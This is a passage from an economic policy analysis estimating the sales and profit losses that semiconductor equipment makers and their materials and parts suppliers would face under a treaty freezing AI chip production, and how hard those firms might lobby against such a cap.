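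The level of the ceiling matters too. Under one that rises by 10 percent a year, ASML's first-year loss would be about €7 billion.

After losing €10.3 billion in sales, ASML would still have sales of about €34 billion, slightly more than its record sales in 2025. ASML plans to ship about 65 standard (low-NA) EUV machines in 2026, up from 44 in 2025. These machines make only advanced chips, so the middle case removes 37.5 percent of them and leaves about 41, slightly fewer than in 2025.

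ASML did not expect most of this growth. In October 2025 it said only that it did not expect 2026 sales to be lower than 2025 sales (ASML 2025). In April 2026 it forecast 2026 sales of €36 billion to €40 billion (ASML 2026). A freeze would return ASML's sales to slightly less than it expected that April.

Profit would fall by a larger percentage than sales because ASML spends about €6.4 billion a year on research and administration however many machines it sells. With a gross margin of 56 percent, 2026 sales should produce an operating profit of about €18.5 billion. Losing €10.3 billion of sales at the same margin would remove €5.8 billion of that, nearly a third. The margin would probably shrink as well, since factory costs would be spread over fewer machines. ASML also has a smaller, separate reason to dislike limits on AI, because it owns a stake in the French AI company Mistral, whose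 revaluation added about €510 million to ASML's third-quarter profit.

The loss looks much larger when measured against ASML's expansion plans. ASML intends to raise its capacity for low-NA EUV and immersion DUV machines (its more advanced DUV type) by 30 percent in 2027. It had been studying another 30 percent increase for 2028 and now wants a larger one. If all machine sales grew by 30 percent in both years, they would reach about €55 billion in 2028. Sales could be higher still, because ASML has negotiated higher prices with its main customers and expects the full effect from 2028.

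How much of that €55 billion a freeze would remove depends on how much of the sales growth comes from AI. If AI and non-AI sales grow at the same rate, ASML would lose about €20 billion in 2028. If non-AI sales stay flat and all the growth comes from AI, it would lose about €33 billion. The loss would probably be closer to €33 billion, because ASML says AI investment is the main reason customers keep raising their forecasts. However, this loss is partly speculative, since ASML hasn't yet built all the capacity or won all the orders. In negotiating compensation, ASML would start from €33 billion, while a finance ministry would prefer €10 billion.

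### Applied Materials, Lam, Tokyo Electron, KLA and Besi

Applied Materials had sales of $10.41 billion in the quarter to October 2026, including $8 billion from chip machines and $1.9 billion from services. Foundry and logic customers accounted for 58 percent of machine sales, DRAM for 33 percent and flash for 9 percent, according to Zacks' *AMAT Q4 Earnings Beat on Record Semiconductor Systems Sales* (2026). Machine sales include equipment for 200-millimetre wafers, which are used for older chips. Applied used to count this equipment under services, according to UDN's *應用材料財報／第4季104億美元創新高 八吋設備業務轉至半導體系統* (2026). Since China also provided 25 percent of revenue, it seems fair to attribute 20 of the 58 percentage points to older technology.

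Applied also sells packaging machines, and it expects its packaging revenue to grow by about 90 percent in 2026. Most of that revenue must be for AI. The published split doesn't list packaging separately, so the logic and memory figures must include it, which makes the 50 percent AI share a little low for Applied.

Lam Research (2026) reported sales of $8.22 billion for the September quarter, with $5.73 billion from machines and $2.49 billion from customer support. A year earlier, about a third of Lam's machine sales were to memory makers. Those sales have since risen by 120 percent, so they should now account for about 46 percent of machine sales. Lam has long sold more flash equipment than its rivals, so the estimate assumes that 26 percent of machine sales are for DRAM and 20 percent for flash.

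Tokyo Electron expects sales of ¥3.7 trillion in the year to March 2027, up 51 percent, according to RTTNews' *Tokyo Electron H1 Profit Jumps; Announces FY Outlook* (2026). It sold ¥1.67 trillion in the first half, so it expects about ¥2 trillion in the second. The company made this forecast despite growing concern about an AI bubble, according to Chiang's *TEL sees 90% profit surge as AI chip demand stays strong* (2026). The table's breakdown of its sales is a guess based on its range of products and its large business in China.

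KLA's inspection machines sell best where chips are hardest to make, so the estimate assigns a larger share of its sales to leading-edge logic. It uses KLA's sales for the year to June 2025, which were about $12.2 billion, with a little over a fifth from service. Sales have grown since then, so the estimated loss is more useful as a percentage of sales than as a dollar figure.

| Firm | Machines as share of all sales | Leading-edge logic | DRAM | Flash | Older technology |
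|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | 73% | 38% | 46% | counted with DRAM | 16% |
| Applied Materials | 77% | 38% | 33% | 9% | 20% |
| Lam Research | 70% | 32% | 26% | 20% | 22% |
| Tokyo Electron | 75% | 35% | 30% | 8% | 27% |
| KLA | 78% | 50% | 22% | 5% | 23% |

The last four columns divide up machine sales. The leading-edge and older-technology figures are assumptions for every firm, as are all of Tokyo Electron's figures except its total sales.

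The estimate for Besi, a Dutch company that makes machines for attaching and bonding chips inside a package, uses different assumptions because Besi's customers have been adding AI packaging capacity faster than AI wafer capacity. It uses growth rates of 30, 60 and 90 percent, so 75, 86 or 90 percent of AI orders are for added capacity. It also assumes that AI accounts for 35, 50 or 70 percent of machine sales, and that service and spare parts make up a fifth of all sales.

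| Firm | Sales used | Low | Middle | High | Middle loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | €44.5bn, 2026 forecast | 12% | 23% | 36% | €10.3bn |
| Applied Materials | $41.6bn, latest quarter times four | 11% | 22% | 34% | $9.0bn |
| Lam Research | $32.9bn, latest quarter times four | 8% | 17% | 28% | $5.7bn |
| Tokyo Electron | ¥3.7tn, forecast to March 2027 | 10% | 19% | 30% | ¥0.7tn |
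| KLA | $12.2bn, year to June 2025 | 11% | 22% | 34% | $2.6bn |
| Besi | €0.6bn, 2024 | 21% | 34% | 50% | €0.2bn |

The differences between the five large firms' estimated losses are small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate. Lam's estimated loss is the smallest because it sells more flash equipment and has a large support business, but a gap of a few points between Lam and Tokyo Electron is weak evidence that Lam would lose less. The estimate that Besi would lose more is more reliable, because AI packaging lines have few other uses. Applied would bear some of Besi's loss too, because it has agreed to buy shares that would raise its stake in Besi to about 20 percent.

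Smaller firms with narrow product ranges could also do worse than the big five. Kokusai Electric, a Japanese maker of deposition machines, increased its quarterly revenue by 35.5 percent to ¥88.6 billion on sales of DRAM and logic equipment (EconoTimes, *KOKUSAI ELECTRIC Revenue Rises 35.5% on Chip Equipment Sales*, 2026). A company that got 80 percent of its revenue from machines, all of them for advanced logic and DRAM, would lose 30 percent of its revenue in the middle case.

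Together the five large firms would lose about $33 billion a year, at 155 yen to the dollar. That is 28 percent of their machine sales, close to the 30 percent in the earlier industry-wide illustration. The match suggests that the arithmetic is right, but it is little evidence that the estimates are accurate, because both calculations rest on similar guesses about AI's share.

### How well the cushions would hold

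Service income is the best protection these companies have. ASML spends about €1.6 billion a quarter on research and administration, and its quarterly installed-base sales, which come from servicing and upgrading machines already in use, are €3.3 billion. ASML doesn't publish its profit margin on those sales, but a 50 percent margin would cover all its research and administration costs. Installed-base sales also grew faster than machine sales in the first nine months of 2026, by 41 percent against 26 percent, according to Infobae's *ASML gana un 57% más hasta septiembre* (2026).

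But some of that growth would disappear under a freeze. ASML's installed-base sales beat its forecast in the third quarter because of demand for speed upgrades, which a chipmaker at its ceiling wouldn't need. If a third of installed-base income comes from upgrades, and AI accounts for the same share of upgrades as of machine sales, a freeze would cost ASML another €1.2 billion a year, raising its total loss in the middle case to 26 percent of sales.

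Services protect the American companies less. Applied's service business has an operating margin of 30.5 percent, compared with 39 percent for its machines. Lam's support business looks larger, at 30 percent of sales, but it includes new machines for older technology as well as spare parts and repairs. It is steadier than the rest of the company. Between the June and September quarters, Lam's machine sales rose by 35 percent while support income hardly moved, and support income would probably also hold steady if machine sales fell.

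Equipment makers can depend less on sales for older technology to offset lost AI orders. China accounted for 35 percent of Lam's sales in the September quarter, but Lam expects a considerable fall in the next quarter as Chinese-owned chipmakers buy less. It expects spending on older technology outside China to pick up in 2027, after little growth in 2026. New American restrictions could further reduce sales to China. An equipment maker might therefore lose its AI orders and part of its Chinese business in the same year.

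Memory buyers outbid by AI companies could replace some of the lost orders, but a rough calculation suggests that ASML's gain would be small and would come only once. If PCs and smartphones use about half of all DRAM, reversing the 11 to 13 percent fall in their sales that CNAS's analysts expected would take about 6 percent more DRAM capacity. In the order formula, memory companies currently buy machines equal to 40 percent of their capacity each year, for which they pay ASML €15 billion. Another 6 percent would be worth a little over €2 billion. The figure could be twice that, since device makers would presumably also put more memory in each phone and laptop if it were cheaper.

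Flash companies could also afford to buy more machines. Kioxia, a Japanese flash maker, increased its quarterly revenue from ¥448 billion to ¥2.48 trillion in a year and kept about 80 percent of it as operating profit, according to figures in RTTNews' *Kioxia Q2 Earnings Surge* (2026). Those margins give it good reason to expand, but AI data centres probably explain part of them, and Kioxia would be foolish to build for demand that a cap was about to slow.

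Memory companies' share of ASML's machine sales rose from 30 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 46 percent in the third quarter of 2026. ASML expects memory-related machine sales to grow by more than 75 percent in 2026. This shift does not much change the estimated effect of a freeze, because the estimate uses the same AI share for memory and leading-edge logic. It would matter a good deal under a ceiling below present output, because idle HBM lines would then reduce ASML's non-AI orders from the customers whose spending had grown fastest.

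Excess demand could also reduce ASML's losses in 2027 and 2028, when it expects customers to want more machines than it can make. If one customer cancels, another may take the machine. Suppose customers want 15 percent more machines than ASML can supply, and a freeze removes 31 percent of that demand. Demand would fall from 115 percent of what ASML can supply to about 79 percent, so ASML would sell 21 percent fewer machines than planned instead of 31 percent fewer. But some of the excess demand may be duplicate orders that customers would drop once the shortage ended, in which case ASML would lose more sales than this estimate suggests.

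### Comparison with four past slumps

Equipment makers have survived worse years than those estimated here. The table uses SEMI's figures for the industry and the companies' own annual figures.

| Slump | World equipment sales | Year sales passed the old peak | What happened at one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $47.7bn in 2000, about $20bn in 2002 | 2017 | Applied, 2000 to 2003: sales down 53%, staff down 37%, research spending down 17% |
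| 2009 | $42.8bn in 2007, $15.9bn in 2009 | 2011 | ASML, 2008 to 2009: sales down 46%, research spending down about 10%; about 1,000 positions cut, mostly temporary |
| 2019 | $64.5bn in 2018, $59.8bn in 2019 | 2020 | Lam, 2018 to 2019: sales down 13%, research spending flat |
| 2023 | $107.6bn in 2022, $106.3bn in 2023 | 2024 | Lam: quarterly sales down 39% in six months, 1,300 jobs cut, research spending up the next year |

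In the middle case, machine sales would fall 28 percent, which is much worse than 2019 or 2023 but much milder than 2001 or 2009. In the high case, they would fall 40 to 50 percent, which is about as bad as 2009.

But a single equipment maker can lose much more than the industry as a whole. Industry sales hardly fell in 2023 because Chinese chipmakers were buying heavily, but memory companies elsewhere stopped ordering. Lam's quarterly sales fell from $5.28 billion to $3.21 billion and didn't pass the earlier level until September 2025. Lam has since hired more people than it dismissed in 2023, adding about 1,900 employees in the September 2026 quarter alone. A freeze in 2027 would come soon after this hiring.

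After 2000, Applied cut about 7 percent of its staff for every 10 percent of sales it lost. At that rate, a 23 percent fall in sales would lead ASML to cut 16 percent of its jobs, or about 7,000 of the 44,000 it had at the end of 2024. This rough estimate is probably too high, because ASML would still be selling more than it did in 2025, when it had about the same number of staff. Most of the lost jobs might be ones that ASML was about to create. That would still hurt the region around its headquarters, though in a different way from mass dismissals.

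All four slumps ended. ASML sold €1.4 billion less in 2009 than in 2008, but €1.6 billion more in 2010 than in 2008, which made up the whole shortfall. Chipmakers had postponed their purchases and made them when demand for chips returned. Under a permanent ceiling, the growth orders would never come back. ASML would lose €10 billion a year once the backlog ran out, and within five years the total would exceed its 2026 revenue.

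Equipment makers would regain a small part of the orders as the machines aged and needed replacing. Most machines in AI fabs are new, so few need replacing yet. If the machines last 20 years, AI orders in the formula would eventually settle at 12 units instead of 10.

Companies also cut less when they expect a recovery. ASML kept nine-tenths of its research spending in 2009 because it would need new machines to sell in 2010 and 2011, and because lithography engineers are very hard to replace. Keeping those engineers would make much less sense if the lost orders were never coming back. A cap could therefore lead to deeper cuts in jobs and research for each euro of lost sales than the 2009 slump did, even though sales would fall less.

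The strongest evidence against this is the slump of 2001, after which the whole industry took 17 years to pass its old peak. For anyone working in the industry in 2001, that was close to permanent. But Applied passed its peak in 2007, and ASML did far better. Its sales grew from less than €3 billion in 2000 to almost €7 billion in 2016, in a market that had not grown, because its newer machines did more and cost more. Equipment makers could still grow this way under a freeze that allowed chipmakers to improve their processes. MIRI's draft treaty would prevent much of this growth because it limits research.

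## Estimating what materials and component suppliers would lose

If governments froze AI chip production at today's level, materials suppliers would keep nearly all their current sales, because those sales depend on how many chips are made. Some parts makers would lose a larger share of their sales than ASML would, because parts for new machines, such as Zeiss's optics for ASML, sell mainly when chip output grows.

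### Wafers

SUMCO, a Japanese company that is the second-largest wafer maker after Shin-Etsu Chemical, is an example of a materials company that built for growth that arrived late. It decided on a large expansion in 2021. Its chairman, Mayuki Hashimoto, told analysts that ten-year simulations had shown no losses, according to Alpha Spread's *Q3-2025 Earnings Call* (2025). But demand was weaker than expected, and customers could not use the wafers they had agreed to buy. They kept to the total volume in their contracts but postponed deliveries.

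SUMCO's sales rose by ¥13.0 billion to ¥409.6 billion in 2025, but its operating profit fell by ¥35.6 billion to ¥1.3 billion, according to Japan IR's *Fiscal Year Ending December 2025 Earnings Presentation* (2026). Much of the fall came from depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads the cost of a plant over several years. The new plant was still reducing profit in late 2026, even after AI demand had filled SUMCO's 300-millimetre lines. *Sumco Aktie*, a German stock analysis, reports that SUMCO earned only ¥2.0 billion on sales of ¥117.5 billion in the September quarter.

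A freeze would leave SUMCO's sales at about ¥440 billion a year but take away the price rise it is waiting for. A 10 percent rise in all its prices would add ¥44 billion a year. SUMCO sells most of its wafers under long contracts that run until 2027 or 2028. Shin-Etsu's contracts date from 2020 and 2021 and expire at the end of 2027 at the earliest, according to *Shin-Etsu Chemical Aktie*. In October 2026 Shin-Etsu began charging more for wafers outside those contracts. A freeze in 2027 would weaken both companies' bargaining position just before they renegotiate.

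The wafer makers have few new plants that a cap could leave underused, because the last expansion made them cautious. SUMCO won't restart projects on new sites unless prices rise significantly, according to Quartr's *Sumco (3436) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Shin-Etsu says a new plant would cost more than twice as much as one did in the last expansion. SUMCO also writes off 40 percent of a plant's remaining value each year, so only about 8 percent of the cost is left to write off after five years.

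A cap below present output would also reduce wafer sales. Hashimoto estimated in November 2025 that AI provided about 20 percent of SUMCO's revenue from 300-millimetre wafers. That figure may be too high because he counted HBM and all logic chips at five nanometres or below, including some phone chips, but AI demand has grown since. If AI's share is 20 percent, a cap at 70 percent of present AI output would reduce that revenue by 6 percent, assuming phone and memory companies took over none of the idle lines.

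Growing demand from other customers would soften the loss. World wafer shipments rose by 13.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and SEMI (2026) credits industrial demand as well as AI, though some of that industrial demand is for power supplies in AI servers. Shin-Etsu also sells PVC, a plastic used mainly in construction. In the half-year to September, PVC earned it ¥86.2 billion, compared with ¥218.9 billion from electronics materials.

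### Photoresists, gases and chemicals

Japanese companies make roughly nine-tenths of the world's photoresist, and JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo are among the largest. Neither publishes the share of its sales that comes from AI chips. Hashimoto estimates that HBM and the most advanced logic chips use 600,000 to 700,000 wafers a month, in a market he expects to approach 10 million by 2028. Advanced wafers go through more exposure steps and need more expensive resists, so AI's share of resist sales should be higher than its share of wafers, and a fifth seems a reasonable guess.

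Idle chemical plants would hurt suppliers much less than idle wafer plants because they cost much less to build. Fujifilm spent ¥7 billion ($44 million) on a building that will help it triple production of a cleaner used after wafer polishing, according to Bloomberg's *Fujifilm expands key chip material output to capture AI demand*. SUMCO spent several hundred billion yen on its expansion. Fujifilm could write off its new building with little effect on its finances.

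Gas companies have even less at stake. Linde and Air Liquide sell most of their gas to steelworks, hospitals and chemical plants. When they build a gas plant beside a fab, they usually insist on a long contract with minimum payments, so the chipmaker would bear much of the cost of overbuilding.

### Packaging film and glass cloth

The plants most at risk of standing idle make glass cloth for chip packages. Nitto Boseki (Nittobo), a Japanese textile and glass company, makes T-glass, which barely expands when heated. A layer of it in the substrate's core stops a large, hot AI package from warping. Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains* puts the company's share of world supply at roughly 90 percent. Making the cloth requires electric furnaces that run at 1,600 to 1,700 degrees Celsius. Output from Nittobo's enlarged Fukushima plant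 won't reach the market until mid-2027.

Nitto Boseki plans to raise T-glass capacity by fiscal 2029 to 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 level (Li, 2026, *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*). In May it had already raised its investment budget from ¥80 billion to ¥120 billion (自由財經, *ABF、玻纖一路漲 日東紡卻按兵不動 財報「1句話」洩真正盤算*), which is roughly a year's sales for the whole company. No other materials supplier covered here is betting so much, relative to its size, on continued growth in AI.

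Nitto Boseki's rivals are expanding too. ZDNet Korea's *프리스마크 "日닛토보 T-글래스 공급부족 갈수록 커진다* gives estimates from Prismark, a market research firm. In early 2026 Nitto Boseki could make 500,000 square metres of cloth, and four rivals together could make 300,000 to 350,000. Its share of capacity was about 60 percent, well below its share of supply, presumably because Nvidia, Google and Amazon insist on its cloth. In 2028 it could have twice its early-2026 capacity and 55 percent of the total, which implies a total capacity of about 1.8 million square metres. If demand in 2026 exceeded total capacity by 30 percent and a freeze held demand at that level, about 40 percent of the 2028 capacity would be idle.

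The outcome could be better than that. The phone industry also uses T-glass, and its demand has grown faster than Nitto Boseki expected. The company says it may ask customers to share the cost of a larger expansion, which would leave them with part of the loss. It once expanded for 5G phone networks, demand fell short, and demand from AI later filled the plant, according to 小島 (2026), in *〈基板向けガラスクロス〉独走する日東紡*. Under a freeze, demand for any surplus capacity would have to come from something other than AI.

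Ajinomoto is in a much safer position, although it has over 95 percent of the market for its insulating film and 70 percent of that film goes into servers and networking. Tom's Hardware's *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts critical chip packaging film supply to China by 30%* reports that the company has committed ¥25 billion since 2023 to raise capacity by about half by 2030. It has bought land for a third plant but doesn't expect to open it until around 2032, so it could still cancel the plant.

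Film is also a small part of the business by sales. Ajinomoto expects total sales of ¥1.767 trillion this fiscal year, mostly from food, according to RTTNews' *Ajinomoto H1 Earnings Climb 43.1%, Raises FY Outlook* (2026). The unit that includes film had sales of ¥37.2 billion in six months of 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Ajinomoto Hastens Chipmaking Film Expansion, Mulls Bigger Outlay* (2022). If film now brings in ¥100 billion a year and half of that comes from film used in AI chips, a complete halt to AI chip production would cost Ajinomoto 3 percent of its sales. It would lose about an eighth of its pre-tax profit, though, because the margin on film is above 50 percent.

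Resonac, which makes etching gases as well as laminates and films for chip packaging, falls between the two. About a third of its sales come from chip and electronic materials, and much of the rest comes from chemicals and other industrial products.

The unit used to measure the cap matters more for packaging materials than for wafers. If a treaty limited the number of chips, designers could keep making packages larger, and each would need more film and glass cloth. Nitto Boseki might then use much of its new plant's capacity.

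### Parts for new machines

A cut in machine orders hurts parts makers more than machine makers, because parts makers have less service income. In the middle case, ASML loses 31 percent of its machine sales but only 23 percent of its total sales. A company that sells ASML only parts for new machines loses 31 percent of those sales, or 37.5 percent if the parts go only into EUV machines.

Zeiss's chip division is close to that position. It is the only company that can make its EUV mirrors, which only ASML can use. ASML owns just under a quarter of the division, so it would share the loss. The Zeiss group also sells microscopes, medical equipment and spectacle lenses. If chip optics make up two-fifths of group sales, a freeze would cost the group about 13 percent of its sales.

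Trumpf, a family-owned German machinery company, depends less on ASML because it also makes machine tools and industrial lasers. It is the only supplier of the laser that turns tin droplets into the plasma that emits EUV light. Its total sales were €4.34 billion in the year to June 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *創浦TRUMPF走過營運谷底 訂單入帳年增7%* (2026). If EUV accounts for a fifth of sales, which is a guess, a freeze would cost Trumpf 7.5 percent of its total.

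Losing even 7.5 percent of sales could hurt Trumpf. dpa-AFX's *Maschinenbauer Trumpf macht Millionenverlust* reported that a general machinery slump cut the company's sales by 16 percent and its operating profit by 88 percent in the year to June 2025. Excluding restructuring costs, profit fell 54 percent. At that ratio, a 7.5 percent loss of sales would cut operating profit by about a quarter. Trumpf had also announced 1,000 job cuts. The following year, its EUV business grew strongly while total sales stayed almost flat, so a freeze would remove some of Trumpf's protection against the next machinery slump.

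VDL, a Dutch industrial group, builds modules and frames for ASML's machines. Its factories can do precision work for other customers, but VDL would have to compete for them with ASML's other suppliers. ASML might also take back some assembly work to keep its own staff busy. Relying on one buyer has hurt VDL before. Its Nedcar factory built cars only for BMW, and car production stopped in early 2024 after BMW ended the contract.

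Some makers of vacuum and power equipment would lose much more than others. Edwards, part of the Swedish group Atlas Copco, sells many of its pumps directly to fabs and services them for years. VAT of Switzerland makes vacuum valves, and the American companies MKS and Advanced Energy make power supplies that also have uses outside chip factories. Ichor and Ultra Clean, which build gas-delivery systems mainly for Lam and Applied, have fewer other sources of revenue. In the middle case, Lam and Applied together would lose 27 percent of their machine sales, and Ichor would probably lose about the same share of its sales.

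China's chip equipment makers would like to buy advanced parts, but American export controls restrict those sales. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains that the 2022 rules apply to components as well as complete machines. The United States also put SMEE, China's leading lithography company, on a trade blacklist. A treaty that restricted chip equipment would probably continue to keep component suppliers from selling to these companies.

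### How inventories make the fall deeper

A parts maker's orders would at first fall by more than machine production, because its customer would use some of the parts it already had in stock. Suppose ASML uses 100 units of a part each year and keeps 50 in its warehouse. A freeze cuts its needs to 69 units a year, so it wants to keep only about 34. It takes 16 from the warehouse and buys 53. The supplier's orders fall by 47 percent in the first year, then recover to 31 percent below their original level. If that supplier also holds half a year's stock of the metal castings it buys, its orders for castings could fall by 60 to 70 percent. A long ASML backlog would delay these declines but wouldn't prevent them.

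Something similar seems to have happened in 2023. Lam's sales fell by 25 percent from the year before, and Applied's rose slightly. Ichor gets most of its revenue from those two companies, and its sales fell by 37 percent, from about $1.28 billion to $0.81 billion. Inventories probably don't explain all the difference. Ichor may have supplied more of the machines that memory companies stopped buying, and it lacked Lam's service income.

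Contracts made the same slump milder but longer for wafer suppliers. SUMCO's customers bought wafers they didn't need and rented warehouses to store them. By November 2025 they had run out of room, and Hashimoto expected them to work down the excess during 2026. Quartr notes that some were building up stocks again by mid-2026 because they feared a shortage. If chipmakers hold four months' supply and decide after a freeze that three is enough, wafer purchases will fall by about 8 percent for one year, even if fabs use as many wafers as before.

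### Who loses most, and who could fail

The table combines these estimates with the middle case for equipment makers. The AI share is what a business could lose directly if AI chip production stopped. The loss under a freeze excludes the temporary effect of inventories.

| Business | AI share of sales | Sales lost under a freeze | Chance of finding other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besi | 40% | 34% | Poor |
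| Zeiss's chip optics | 42% | 31% | Almost none |
| VDL's work for ASML | 42% | 31% | Fair, but slow |
| Ichor, Ultra Clean | 36% | 27% | Poor |
| ASML | 31% | 23% | Fair |
| Applied Materials, KLA | 29% | 22% | Fair |
| Tokyo Electron | 26% | 19% | Fair |
| Lam Research | 23% | 17% | Fair |
| Trumpf (whole group) | 10% | 8% | Good for machine tools, none for EUV lasers |
| Nitto Boseki | 40% | About 0 | Fair, mainly phones |
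| SUMCO | 20% | About 0 | Good |
| JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | 20% | About 0 | Good |
| Resonac | 10% | About 0 | Good |
| Shin-Etsu Chemical | 7% | About 0 | Good |
| Ajinomoto | 3% | About 0 | Fair for film |

The AI shares for Nitto Boseki, Resonac, Shin-Etsu and the resist makers are guesses. SUMCO's is the figure for its 300-millimetre wafers, applied to the whole company. The estimates for Zeiss and VDL assume that their sales follow the value of ASML's machine sales. Zeiss would lose more than 31 percent if most of its income came from EUV.

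Small parts makers are the most likely to fail. ASML wants to make 30 percent more of its main machines in 2027, so its suppliers have to invest now. A company that borrowed to double its workshop for one customer, and then lost half its orders in a year, could run out of cash long before ASML was in trouble. ASML could lend it money or buy it, but might not notice in time, because ASML has thousands of suppliers and knows least about the companies that sell to those suppliers.

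A supplier's failure would also affect chips the cap doesn't cover, because fabs that make car or phone chips need spare parts for the same machines. If the only qualified maker of a valve or ceramic part closed, ASML or Lam would have to approve a replacement, which can take months, and some machines could sit idle in the meantime. Zeiss's failure would be far worse because it would stop production of new EUV machines for every kind of chip, but Zeiss is profitable and ASML would almost certainly rescue it.

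SUMCO's accounts look weak, but it could probably survive even a complete halt to AI chip production. It is on course to earn roughly ¥130 billion before depreciation in 2026. If it lost a fifth of its sales, or ¥88 billion, and saved half of that in running costs, it would still earn about ¥85 billion, roughly twice its current investment spending. A 10 percent fall in wafer prices would cut earnings by another ¥35 billion and leave little to repay its debt of ¥251 billion. If SUMCO then went bankrupt, lenders or a buyer would probably keep the plants running, because the wafers would still sell for more than they cost to make.

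Nitto Boseki would be in more danger if a deep cut came in 2028, after it had paid for its new furnaces but before they had earned much. If its supply of cloth fell, rivals could replace some of it, but their quality lags, according to a Korean circuit-board industry source quoted by ZDNet Korea. Makers of expensive phones use the same cloth, so they would face a shortage even though the treaty did not restrict phones.

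## Predicting how hard the companies would fight

Equipment makers would probably fight a cap on AI chip output harder than they have fought the controls on sales to China, because a cap would reduce their sales everywhere. But their record against those controls suggests they could weaken or delay a cap more easily than they could stop one the American government firmly wanted.

### Why a few large losers organize well

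The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake often defeat much larger ones. When a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including members who did nothing, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. A self-interested member pays for a campaign only if:

own loss avoided × change in the chance of success > own cost

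ASML passes this test easily. A freeze would cost it about €5.8 billion of operating profit a year in the middle case. If a €100 million campaign lowered the chance of a treaty by five percentage points, it would save ASML an expected €290 million a year. ASML could pay for the campaign without help from Applied or Lam and still expect to gain in the first year. A citizen who fears dying in an AI catastrophe has more at stake than any shareholder, but a €50 donation hardly changes the chance of a treaty, so Olson would expect most people not to give it.

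Olson's argument works best when the group is small and its members want the same thing. The five large equipment makers would all lose from a freeze, and they already have an organization they could use, SEMI. Applied, ASML, KLA and Lam signed a SEMI letter asking Congress to extend a tax credit for chip manufacturing. But Samsung and SK Hynix signed it too, and both might earn scarcity rent under a ceiling, so SEMI's members would find it harder to agree about a ceiling than about a tax credit.

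The argument also depends on nobody organizing the people who would benefit. That is doubtful here, because wealthy donors already pay for campaigns on AI risk, and governments that see AI as a security threat can act without a mass movement.

Richard Baldwin and Frédéric Robert-Nicoud's *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying* (2007) offers an explanation for why governments help declining industries more than growing ones. Suppose a factory costs $100 million to build. In a growing industry, factories are worth about what they cost. If the owners win a subsidy that makes each one worth $120 million, new companies build factories until competition brings the value back to $100 million, and the original owners gain little. In a declining industry, a factory might be worth only $60 million. A subsidy that raises its value to $80 million attracts no new companies, because building a factory still costs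 $100 million, so the existing owners keep the whole gain and have more reason to lobby than owners in a growing industry.

This theory applies when owners can't recover what they have spent and newcomers can enter easily in good times. Equipment makers' costs are hard to recover, since a hall built to assemble EUV machines has few other uses. But a tax credit for ASML would not lead newcomers to build EUV machines. Even in a boom, ASML keeps most of what it gains by lobbying, so it has good reason to lobby in good times and bad. The theory fits small parts makers better, because new machine shops can open when business is good. A freeze would give those shops a much stronger reason to lobby, but there are so many of them that they would face Olson's free-rider problem.

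The theory also suggests two rounds of opposition. While governments were negotiating, equipment makers would still be growing and would try to prevent the ceiling. Two or three years after the ceiling took effect, when their backlog had run out, they would have idle factories and would press for a higher one. Because MIRI's draft has annual limits, they could try again every year.

### What the companies spend on lobbying

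Applied's lobbying has grown quickly while its business was growing too. Applied Materials (2026) published these totals for its federal lobbying, which OpenSecrets compiled from official Senate records:

| Year | Applied's federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| 2018 | $830,000 |
| 2019 | $830,000 |
| 2020 | $950,000 |
| 2021 | $1,210,000 |
| 2022 | $1,910,000 |
| 2023 | $1,990,000 |
| 2024 | $2,410,000 |
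| 2025 | $3,340,000 |

US controls on chip equipment probably explain some of the growth in Applied's spending, but the totals can't show how much. The United States introduced its main controls in October 2022. Applied's spending had already doubled in the two years before, while Congress was debating subsidies for chip factories, and it rose by only 4 percent in 2023. The largest increase came in 2025. Legis1, a service that tracks legislation, lists several other issues that mattered to Applied that year, including wider tax credits and a threatened 100 percent tariff on imported chips.

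American lobbying reports don't break down spending by issue and don't have to include the client's position. Tanielian's *Lobbying Report* (2026), for example, lists the MATCH Act among the subjects of one client's lobbying, together with export rules, factory subsidies and AI, but doesn't show whether the client wanted the bill passed. The spending totals can also miss what trade associations do with a member's money. A coalition of investors, ICCR (2024), published a shareholder's appeal for Applied to disclose more.

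Applied could easily afford to spend much more on lobbying. In the middle case, a freeze would cost it $9 billion in machine sales a year, or about $3.5 billion in operating profit at its usual margin. It spent about 0.1% of that profit figure on lobbying in 2025.

### The 2022 controls and what happened to sales

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell equipment to Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. The rules covered logic chips at roughly 16 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, and flash memory with at least 128 layers. They also stopped Americans from supporting such fabs without a licence, so Applied, Lam and KLA had to withdraw engineers within days.

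Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls in 2023, but these were less strict. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service machines in advanced Chinese fabs, while American companies can't.

Lam warned that the 2022 rules could cost it up to $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023. Its sales to China did fall at first. The companies' annual reports show what happened next:

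| Sales to China | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lam Research (year to June) | $5.4bn | $4.5bn | $6.3bn |
| Applied Materials (year to October) | $7.3bn | $7.2bn | $10.1bn |
| ASML | €2.9bn | €7.3bn | €10.2bn |

Chinese chipmakers were buying machines for older chips, which most of the rules didn't cover, and many bought early because they expected tighter rules. ASML also had a backlog of Chinese orders, which it could fill in 2023 because customers elsewhere had postponed theirs. By 2025 China was still worth about $19 billion a year to Applied, Lam and KLA together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

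The companies therefore complained about the controls while selling more to China than ever. Their restraint in those years is weak evidence of how they would react to a rule that actually reduced their sales. Under an output ceiling, they couldn't make up the loss by selling AI chipmakers more of the permitted machines, because the chipmakers would have no use for them.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act is a better test, because it would close some of these gaps. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, introduced it on 2 April 2026 with support from both parties. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt controls as strict as the American ones. If they didn't, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies, on the grounds that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines use American technology.

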